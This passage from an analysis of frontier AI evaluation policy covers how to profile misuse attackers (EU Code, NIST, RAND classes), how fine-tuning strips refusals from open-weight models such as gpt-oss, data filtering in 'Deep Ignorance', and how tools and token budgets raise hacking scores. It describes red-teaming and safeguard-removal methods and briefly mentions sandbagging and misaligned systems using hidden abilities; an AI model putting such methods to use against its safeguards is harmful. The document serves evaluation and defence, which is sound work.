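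Keeping the requirements up to date is the harder problem. The drafters recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. A figure for tokens or dollars could be badly out of date by the next review. They also suggested that the AI Office issue guidance between reviews, which would be a better place for such figures than the Code itself. Regulators also have biases. People blame them more readily for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful product, so they might demand more testing than the risk justifies. A government that wants to attract AI companies could demand too little.

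A standards body could agree on a scoring table for AI, as the smartcard groups did for chips. Developers would then know in advance what was expected of them, and different evaluators could reach similar verdicts. The AI Act leaves room for this, because developers can rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that companies can follow to show compliance. The drafters also accepted that signatories might rely on international standards that cover the same topics.

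It may be too early for a committee to set a standard. Elicitation for dangerous abilities may lack an established state of the art, like the functions that ANSSI refuses to certify. Committees also work slowly and depend on experts from the companies whose products they will judge, because those companies employ many of the people who understand the subject. If the standard turns out to be too weak, it is hard to hold anyone responsible, because the developer followed it, the evaluator applied it, and the committee members have gone back to their jobs.

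These parties can divide the decisions among themselves, as they do in Common Criteria. For frontier AI, the developer now writes the scenario, picks the attacker, sets the budget and judges the result, though outsiders do some of the testing. The choice of attacker is probably the easiest of these jobs to hand to someone else, because it depends less on knowing the model than on knowing who might want to misuse it. Police and intelligence agencies may know more about that than any AI company does.

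## Choosing the attacker an AI test stands in for

The EU's Code requires developers to match the misuse actors in their own risk scenarios, so someone has to describe those actors before testing starts. NIST's draft US guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), explains how. The developer writes a "threat profile" that covers the harmful task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how that would lead to harm. The developer also breaks the attack into steps and works out which ones the model could help with. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government would use a tool for finding software flaws in different ways.

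For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests three attackers who don't work for a state: an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to a laboratory, an individual with a relevant PhD or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. The developer then considers each attacker's scientific experience, available time, and ability to get materials, get hold of an AI model and use it well, and has to supply the figures itself.

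### A ransomware gang on paper

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The criminals have to get into the network, reach the systems that hold patient records, lock them and collect the money. The model could plausibly help with all but the last step, so the evaluator builds tasks around the first three. The reference attacker might look like this (the figures are invented).

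| | The gang | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four people for three months | 12 person-months of work, or a good reason why less is enough |
| Skill with AI | Can adapt published scaffolds but not invent new methods | Testers who can do the same, with time to try several scaffolds |
| Money and equipment | $50,000 and rented computers | A token limit based on what $50,000 would buy |
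| Prior knowledge | Two members have broken into company networks before | At least two professional penetration testers |
| Access | Several paid accounts, safeguards on | The product, and a helpful-only version |

If a developer states the size and budget of the criminal gang its test stands in for, a reviewer can object that real gangs are larger or richer. That objection is hard to make if the developer has written only "a moderately resourced cybercriminal". Police who have investigated such gangs could also correct the figures.

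A test based on this gang also covers any attacker who is no stronger in any row, such as an amateur with one account and a free weekend. It doesn't cover a hospital technician with $500 and a password to the network. The gang has far more money and time, but the technician starts with access and knowledge that the gang lacks, so the developer needs a second profile.

### More labour and more skill

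*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains when a test like this is reliable. A red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If a red team more capable than those people can't cause the harm, they presumably can't either. Judging whether the red team is more capable mostly means comparing labour and skill. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled.

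Redwood compares the red team with the whole pool of attackers, which is important when a single success would be a disaster. If each of 50 attackers working independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. A red team that made only one attacker's effort would probably find nothing. But the pool may be weaker than its total hours suggest, because people working separately repeat each other's failures, while a red team can share notes.

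The comparison works only for a fixed set of conditions. No developer can assemble a team that outdoes all the world's machine-learning researchers, who may publish a better scaffold next month. Redwood proposes rerunning the tests as methods improve, because a red team can read the same papers as a terrorist. Retesting helps only if the developer can still act on the new result, so the model must remain secure on the developer's own servers.

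Evaluators can match an attacker's hours more easily than the attacker's skill. NIST acknowledges that a developer may be unable to reproduce an attacker's rare expertise, and that imitating some attackers realistically would be dangerous or unethical. It suggests compensating for a weaker red team by giving it more access to the model or dividing a hard task into pieces. If the evaluators still have fewer resources than the attacker, NIST says the developer should account for this when interpreting the result.

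NIST also recommends giving the red team a clear goal and an incentive to reach it. Contractors paid the same whether or not they succeed may stop at the first serious obstacle, which a determined attacker wouldn't do.

An evaluator can also vary the elicitation to represent different attackers. AISI uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to the resources of different malicious actors, who vary in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject, and access to computing power. AISI gives no figures for these differences. In the hospital case, an evaluator could run the same tasks with a novice's plain prompts, then an expert's prompts, and then an expensive scaffold that runs many copies of the model.

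Testing a model with both novices and experts would show who could use it to cause harm, as well as the most anyone managed to get out of it. Who could use it matters because there are many more novices than experts. Testing only with experts could also make the model seem more dangerous in a novice's hands than it is, since an expert notices the model's mistakes and a novice may act on them and get stuck.

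### What each release gives the attacker

The reference attacker's access and the version evaluators should test both depend on how the developer releases the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "model" broadly for this purpose, generally including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. A developer therefore can't meet the Code's requirements by testing only the version it sells with safeguards in place.

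| Release | What the attacker can do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded interface | Send prompts, open several accounts and build a scaffold around the interface | The product with its safeguards on, and a helpful-only version to see what an attacker would gain by getting past them |
| Interface with fine-tuning | All of that, and train the model on their own examples through the developer's service | The product after the red team has fine-tuned it through the same service, and a helpful-only version |
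| Downloadable weights | Remove the safeguards, fine-tune in private, and keep trying for years | A helpful-only version that the evaluator has also fine-tuned for the dangerous task |
| Stolen weights | The same, if the thief has enough computing power to run the model | The same, using the most capable version a thief could reach, even if it is unreleased |
| Internal use | Misuse a staff account, possibly with fewer safeguards and more powerful tools | The most capable internal version, with the tools and protections that staff have |

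A developer that offers its model only through an interface can watch for misuse and close accounts, so an attacker may have little time. But a developer that tests only for this kind of access assumes that nobody will steal the weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cites experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could steal a frontier model's weights, or might already have done so. A developer could reasonably use the first row for attackers its security can keep out and the stolen-weights row for all others.

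Stealing a model matters less if the attacker can download a better one for free. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if at least one downloadable model is more capable.

The insider, in the last row, is easy to forget because the model may not be on sale yet. The Code's definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated a company, and AI systems with access to sensitive resources. An employee may be able to use a new model weeks before the public version has full safeguards.

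### When nobody is attacking

Some harms can happen without an attacker. An office worker might accidentally tell an AI agent to delete the wrong files, or people might lose the ability to direct a model or shut it down. With no attacker to imitate, the standard is to test the model under the conditions in which people are expected to use it.

Evaluators need to describe the conditions the model will work under in as much detail as they would describe an attacker, including its tools and permissions, how long it works without a break, how many copies run together, and when a person checks the work. If customers will let a coding agent work overnight on live software, evaluators will learn very little about the risk from a ten-minute test in an empty folder. The description should also include ordinary mistakes, such as vague instructions or permissions broader than the job requires. NIST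 suggests considering researchers who might cause harm unintentionally because they lack safety expertise.

A larger red team helps less with loss of control than with misuse. For misuse, evaluators only have to find what other people could get the model to do. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator had found. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem, in which evaluators have to estimate what the model itself might do when given new inputs after release. Comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with those of attackers can't provide that estimate.

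### Ten professionals and a million euros

The Code gives figures for only one kind of attacker, an outside group without state backing that tries to steal a model's weights. The group is roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

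If "several months" means four, the thieves put in 40 person-months. Assuming a testing team has five people and uses the Code's suggested 20 business days, it puts in about five person-months, an eighth as much.

The comparison is limited because the drafters wrote this profile for security. A developer must set a goal that names the attackers its defences should keep out, and these thieves are among them. They are skilled at breaking into networks but may know nothing about biology or how to get the best work out of a model. Evaluators may not need 40 person-months, since the developer gives them access and they don't have to break in. But a developer that plans its security for these thieves and accepts that they might succeed should explain why five person-months of testing can stand in for whatever they do with the stolen model.

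The figures almost certainly come from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report on protecting model weights, which the drafters refer to elsewhere in the Code, divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes for the theft of research ideas.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
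|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
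| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The thief described in the Code matches RAND's OC3 category, except that the budget is in euros instead of dollars. OC3 also includes insiders, who have far fewer resources than the outside group but already have access to the company.

Five testers working for a month put in more labour than an OC2 operation but much less than an OC3 operation. An OC4 operation takes 1,200 person-months, about 240 times what the testers put in.

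These classes help decide whom a company's security can keep out, and therefore which row of the release table applies. They are less useful for describing someone who wants to misuse a model, because RAND puts every attacker on one scale and gives each class all the abilities of those below it. NIST's lone scientist with a PhD might have an OC1 budget but know more about dangerous biology than a hundred hackers. Zhang found the same problem with ranking attackers from weak to strong. RAND acknowledges that the scale is a simplification and encourages readers to adapt it to the attackers that concern them.

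Budgets can also make an attacker look weaker than it is. RAND points out that states reuse tools and infrastructure, so each new attack costs them much less than developing it from scratch. The same is probably true of elicitation. A group that has built a good scaffold for one model can try it on the next for little more than the cost of the tokens.

### More attackers than testers

The most serious objection to this approach is that evaluators can't outdo every attacker. There are more potential attackers than testers, and they can keep trying after the test ends. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but doubts that they can match states. Outsiders also can't easily find out what states can do, because that information is classified. Even the experts RAND consulted agreed less about the top two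 classes of attacker than about the bottom three.

Evaluators have some advantages over attackers. Under the Code, developers should give them the model's system prompt, relevant training data and past test results where appropriate, so they may know where to look for a dangerous ability. They can also work with a model that doesn't refuse. If the ransomware gang would spend six of its 12 person-months getting past safeguards, evaluators testing the model's abilities can skip that work and do the rest in six.

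Evaluators can also get expert help more easily than attackers can. A developer can openly advertise for a virologist, while a terrorist risks exposure with every person they approach. Government agencies can help too because, as NIST notes, they have sensitive information about threats and past incidents that companies lack.

These advantages are probably enough against amateurs and many criminals, provided the testers use them and the weights stay secure. They protect much less against a state that can steal the model. It is somewhat reassuring that a capable state might find it easier to attack directly than to spend months getting help from a model. But this doesn't hold if the model can do something the state's own experts can't, or can do their work far more cheaply and on a larger scale.

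Once the weights are public, most of the evaluators' advantages disappear, because attackers can work on the model as freely as they can.

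## When the attacker can fine-tune the model

If an attacker can fine-tune a model, an evaluator can no longer count its refusals as protection. Finding that the model lacks a skill is also less reassuring, because the attacker may be able to teach it that skill.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* measures the first problem by multiplying a model's accuracy on a test of risky biology by the share of harmful requests it complies with. A model that answers 60 percent of the questions correctly but complies with only 5 percent of harmful requests scores 3 percent. If someone removes its safeguards and it complies with every harmful request, it scores 60 percent, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

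The second problem is harder to measure, because the result depends on how much training the evaluator tries. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers need to test a model under hostile fine-tuning before releasing its weights. It asks them to consider the range of altered versions others might make, including by editing the weights directly or merging the model with another.

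### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work.

The researchers' reference attacker has technical expertise, a strong system for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, so they were probably more skilled than almost anyone who would misuse the model.

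They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser, and gave it extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges, giving it a command line and web access.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
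|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model | One point ahead on one of four internal tests, behind on the other three | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Ahead overall, mostly by small margins | Not compared |
| Human experts | Ahead on long written answers, behind on finding errors in protocols | No measured baseline |

Refusals can mislead an evaluator about what a model is able to do. On the test with long written answers, the released version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 percent.

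Fine-tuning made little difference to hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, and training on hacking didn't fix these. In the hardest tests, which simulated whole networks, every model scored zero without hints. The researchers tried several other methods, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would risk being noticed.

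OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell below that level. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the earlier judgement of o3. If OpenAI underestimated o3, it could have made the same mistake about gpt-oss.

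The test may also have fallen short of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their scaffolds were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not repeat the training. OpenAI says it asked outsiders for a review because the fine-tuning took so many resources. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, using data OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR counted five of its six most urgent requests as fully met, including one for a clearer account of the attacker's computing power, expertise and data.

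The sixth was for clear criteria on when to call a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can see a lot of what OpenAI tried, but not which scores would have stopped the release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to make the attacker's training less effective. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learns about a dangerous subject is harder to train for misuse. They trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some, they first removed training documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with risky biology. The strictest version of this filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents.

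The team then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

The team then fine-tuned the models as an attacker would, for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the model's weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. A few hundred steps were typically enough to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training.

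In the 2026 conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands. By a rough calculation, the longest attack would take about nine hours and cost less than $20 on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Attacking a larger model would cost more, but computing power would still not be the main obstacle at this scale.

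Good training text is much more expensive. The dataset the team used, together with related tests and data, cost its makers more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think a real attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts. They also say nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the danger of the resulting model. A developer that reports only the number of training steps its model withstood therefore leaves out the attacker's largest cost.

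An attacker can also get around filtering by giving the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when the team supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents beat every defence the team tried. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and then tests it without a search tool would miss this attack.

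O'Brien (2026) now worries that the paper was too optimistic. When writing it in 2025, he assumed a model would add little for someone who could already search for the documents. By autumn 2026, AI agents were helping him enormously with work he already knew how to do. He thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and he fears companies are treating it as a robust solution.

Wallace and colleagues had less success with milder filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two results may be compatible, since a model can still learn a lot from half of a very large collection.

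Filtering can also fail when the missing data are public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a specialised biology model whose developers had left dangerous material out of its training data. Other researchers partly restored the missing abilities by fine-tuning the model. GovAI concludes that filtering slows attackers but doesn't fully block them.

### The Kimi models

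In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, which the agencies had considered the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

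Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 considerably more reliable over long tasks than the open-weight models the company had tested before. But in the vulnerability research tests, K3 did not turn its findings into a confirmed security impact.

These results are good evidence of how K3 compared with models attackers could already download. To judge the effect of publishing K3's weights, an evaluator would also want to know how far K3 gets after fine-tuning, and whether the same training would take GLM-5.2 as far. If fine-tuning took K3 to step 25 but left GLM-5.2 at step 11, the release would give attackers much more than the original six-step difference suggests.

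Moonshot tried to limit hacking ability in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company reduced the hacking data before releasing the weights. O'Brien thinks the effect on Moonshot's private benchmarks looks weak. Even if the effect were large, evaluators would still need to test whether they could train the skills back in. Hacking data may be easier to replace than dangerous biology data, because practice challenges and their solutions are widely available online.

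### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

If a model becomes dangerous after evaluators fine-tune it, its developer can object that the evaluators taught it to be dangerous. With enough good data, evaluators could probably make almost any large model better at biology, so the result may reflect their dataset more than the model.

Others think fine-tuning mostly exposes what a model can already do. Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. They say it usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes an ability seem lost, and that a little more training on a relevant task can bring the ability back.

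The distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model, even though it makes no difference to the victims of an attack, because it affects what the attacker needs. If the ability is already there, a few examples may be enough to bring it out. If the attacker has to teach it, they need data and probably experts, and they could use the same data on a different model.

Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that safeguards had hidden or teach a model something new, and *Deep Ignorance* shows both. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models trained on unfiltered data, with safeguards added after training, quickly regained their knowledge of risky biology. General encyclopedia articles are very unlikely to have taught them that, so the safeguards must have been hiding it. The models trained on filtered data gained nothing from the same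 articles and improved only with relevant scientific text, which suggests they were learning something new.

Evaluators can also vary the size of the training set to help tell whether fine-tuning taught the model a skill or drew out one it already had. If 50 examples raise a model's score from 10 to 60 percent on hundreds of questions about other topics, the examples can't contain most of the answers. The model probably knew them, or could work them out, and only needed to learn how to respond. If the score rises slowly over hundreds of millions of tokens, the training more likely taught the model the answers. Many cases will fall in between, especially for skills such as hacking, where a model may combine things it already knows in a new way.

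Testing on held-out tasks, which were not in the training set, guards against memorised answers. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional hacking challenges for the final test and used a separate set to decide when to stop training. They also blocked websites that contained solutions. But success on held-out tasks doesn't show that the model had the ability before fine-tuning, because the training may have taught it a skill that also works on new tasks.

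It is also hard to decide how similar the training material should be to the test. METR urged OpenAI to add training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI agreed to add it. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. Adding it was sensible for a worst-case test, since an attacker would also practise the skill they needed, but it makes a higher ProtocolQA score harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues also used a new 52-question test based on protocols that experts had used in the laboratory and that did not appear online, so a gain on that test is less likely to come from familiar material.

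Comparing the model with others is more useful for the release decision, because it works under either explanation. Evaluators can fine-tune an existing open-weight model with the same data and budget. If the existing model reaches the same score, the new release gives an attacker little that they couldn't already get. Wallace and colleagues could not fine-tune all the rival models, so they underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, which is safer than making it look smaller.

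But a developer shouldn't rely on comparison alone. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last. Every developer can describe its addition as small, but after ten releases attackers have a model that scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues raise this concern themselves and say developers must also consider the absolute level of risk.

### Legal limits on modification

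Lawmakers have tried to set numerical thresholds for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Fine-tuning such a model would have created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the original developer would have had to consider the risks from the modified version as well as from the original.

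Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that it took to train the original.

Both numbers are far too high to use as an elicitation budget, which would require evaluators to try every modification for which the original developer remains responsible. At the chip price assumed earlier, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $42 million, several times the most that OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05 percent as many tokens as the model's original training. A limit of one third would allow about 600 times more, and even Anthropic's old 1 percent rule would have allowed about 18 times more. The models in that study are too small for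 the EU's rules to apply, but the proportions show how much fine-tuning can happen below the limit.

The limits also measure computing power, which is the wrong resource for setting an elicitation budget. Removing a model's refusals takes little computing power but may increase the risk more than a huge training run on legal documents would. The budget has to include the attacker's data and expertise, which neither limit counts.

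These numbers make more sense as a way to divide legal duties between companies, although they could leave a gap. METR notes that OpenAI's attacker scenario did not cover, for example, a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. If the start-up stays below the legal limit, it may not have to test the result as a new model, and the original developer may not have tested anything like it.

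### When to fine-tune

Evaluators should fine-tune the model whenever the reference attacker could, whether through the developer's service or with downloaded or stolen weights. They should base the training budget, including data and expert help, on the attacker's profile. They should then test the fine-tuned model with the search tools and documents the attacker would have.

If the attacker can use the model only through a guarded interface and the weights are secure, a helpful-only model is normally enough for the capability test. It is also enough if that model already reaches the danger level, since further training can't make the result more reassuring. A short fine-tuning run may still be worthwhile if evaluators suspect that the model is sandbagging or has never learned to use the tools in the test. They should keep the training set small so that they don't teach the model a skill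 its users couldn't add.

A helpful-only version takes one extra round of training, which is probably cheap for a developer that has already built the model. A fine-tuning test on the scale of OpenAI's attacker could cost more than $1 million in computing power, not counting specialist data and staff. The developer must also protect the altered model. Wallace and colleagues did not publish theirs.

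Many smaller developers can't afford this. They could test against a poorer attacker and state the budget, but the results would be little guide to what criminals or states with more money could do. They could also share the cost of specialist data or give outside auditors full access first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes staged releases, in which progressively larger groups get access to a model. For an open-weight model, developers have to run the expensive test before the public can download the weights.

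## Tools, scaffolds and inference compute

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model can still make it more capable. Anyone with an account can connect the model to tools, download or write a scaffold, and pay for more tokens. None of this requires access to the weights, so a developer can't prevent it by keeping them secure. Evaluators therefore have to include all three in their tests, however the developer releases the model.

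### What each one adds

Tools let a model act on its guesses and check them. Without tools, a model can only describe a possible flaw in a login page, but with a command line it can send a request, read the error message and correct itself. Tools also make up for a model's weak skills and gaps in its training data. For example, a model can write and run a short program to do arithmetic, or search the web for a flaw that became public after its training.

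A scaffold can make the model plan before it acts. Other designs in AISI's list of elicitation methods generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. Scaffolds also help with the limit on how much text a model can read at once. The record of a long hacking attempt outgrows that limit, so many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

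More inference compute lets a model take more steps, reason more at each step or make more attempts. It helps little without suitable tools and scaffolding. A chatbot that answers once and stops can't use 50 million tokens, and an agent without compaction runs out of space in its context window. An evaluator who raises only the token limit may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model has reached the limit of its abilities.

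An evaluator standing in for the invented ransomware gang, which had $50,000 and could adapt published scaffolds, might set the three budgets like this.

| | What the evaluator limits | A budget that matches the gang |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model gets, and spending on paid ones | Anything the gang could download, rent or buy, including web search |
| Scaffold | Skilled staff time and the number of designs tried | Several weeks adapting the best published scaffolds, using practice tasks that don't appear in the test |
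| Inference compute | Tokens per attempt and attempts per task | Whatever $50,000 buys at current prices |

The scaffold budget is the hardest to set, because a very good engineer can accomplish more in a week than an average one can in a month. The token budget can mostly be calculated from prices. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in March 2026, and always less than $60. At those prices the gang could afford between 800 and 5,000 runs against a single hospital, while an evaluator who gives each task five runs spends less than $300 on it.

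In 2025, AISI cited a 2023 estimate that elicitation is worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. If cost rises in line with compute, elicitation could make a model that cost $100 million to train perform like one that cost $500 million to $2 billion. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it predates agents that can make good use of tens of millions of tokens, and a single range doesn't show how much the gain depends on the task.

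### Seven benchmarks, up to 100 million tokens

In June 2026, AISI researchers measured that dependence in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study covers up to 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models and seven benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The researchers ran six models on the five benchmarks that didn't involve hacking. For the two that did, they reused earlier AISI results from ten models on one and five on the other.

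Each model had five runs at every hacking task and always received feedback on whether it had succeeded. It had ten runs at every other task. In five of them, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct (or its score, on the medical benchmark), and the run ended once the answer was fully correct.

The team deliberately kept the method simple. Every model in the main experiment used the same basic scaffold, which compacted the record once it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a separate model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

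The table compares the largest budget that published tests typically use with the limit in this study. The gains are averages across models and both feedback conditions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Limit in the study | Result of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points |
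| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 points |
| AISI's short hacking challenges | 71 | Not compared | 50 million | All ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones (simulated attack on a company network) | 1, with 32 steps | Not compared | 100 million | Three of five models still improving |

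Ten times the usual budget added almost 12 points on FrontierMath, while more than 600 times the usual budget added 0.3 on HealthBench. This is probably because a model working on a mathematics problem can run code, notice that an answer fails and try again. HealthBench provides no tools, and a model giving medical advice has little to check it against. Humanity's Last Exam fits this explanation less well, since models had no tools there either and still gained a lot. They gained 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, so feedback accounts for some of the gain.

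The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems, each worth more than eight points, and the spread around the average was about 11 points either way. The small gains in software are also easy to misread, because testers already use large token budgets on software tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent, and an evaluator who stops at 1 million would miss most of that gain.

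On the short hacking challenges, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. The team counted a gain of as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement, so some models may have had little left to gain. On The Last Ones, two models had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have got stuck, whereas Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no levelling off among seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system.

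McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they tried only one scaffold and no elaborate search methods. An attacker who spends a few weeks improving the scaffold may get better results with the same number of tokens.

### Why newer models may lose more

A token limit cuts off long tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

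When an evaluator stops long tasks early, a newer model that was halfway to a solution scores zero, the same as an older model that would have failed anyway. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets.

AISI also calculated each model's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' horizons from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, for example, they would double about every three months at the larger one.

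The 14-hour estimate probably extends beyond any task the models attempted, because the longest of the short hacking tasks AISI described in May 2026 would have taken a person 12 hours. The two newest models at the time also succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the evaluator needed harder tasks for them more than a bigger token budget.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed budget does not always understate newer models' abilities. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed in this way, and solved them more reliably on five. But on four of the six, newer models used fewer tokens per solution, so they can do more within a fixed budget. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A fixed budget is therefore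 most likely to understate a new model's abilities on long tasks that let it check its work, which include many hacking tasks.

This is a problem for the exemption in the EU's Code that lets a developer skip outside evaluators if its new model scores no higher than a reference model on lightweight benchmarks. With a limit of 1 million tokens, the two models might tie even if the new one would score far higher at 50 million, and the developer could truthfully report that it had treated both the same.

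### One long run or many short ones

An attacker with 10 million tokens can use them in one long run or in ten runs of 1 million each. A long run gives the model time to explore and recover from mistakes, while separate short runs help when the model tends to commit to a bad idea at the start. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's full budget, counting ten short runs as a success if any of them succeeded.

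| | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
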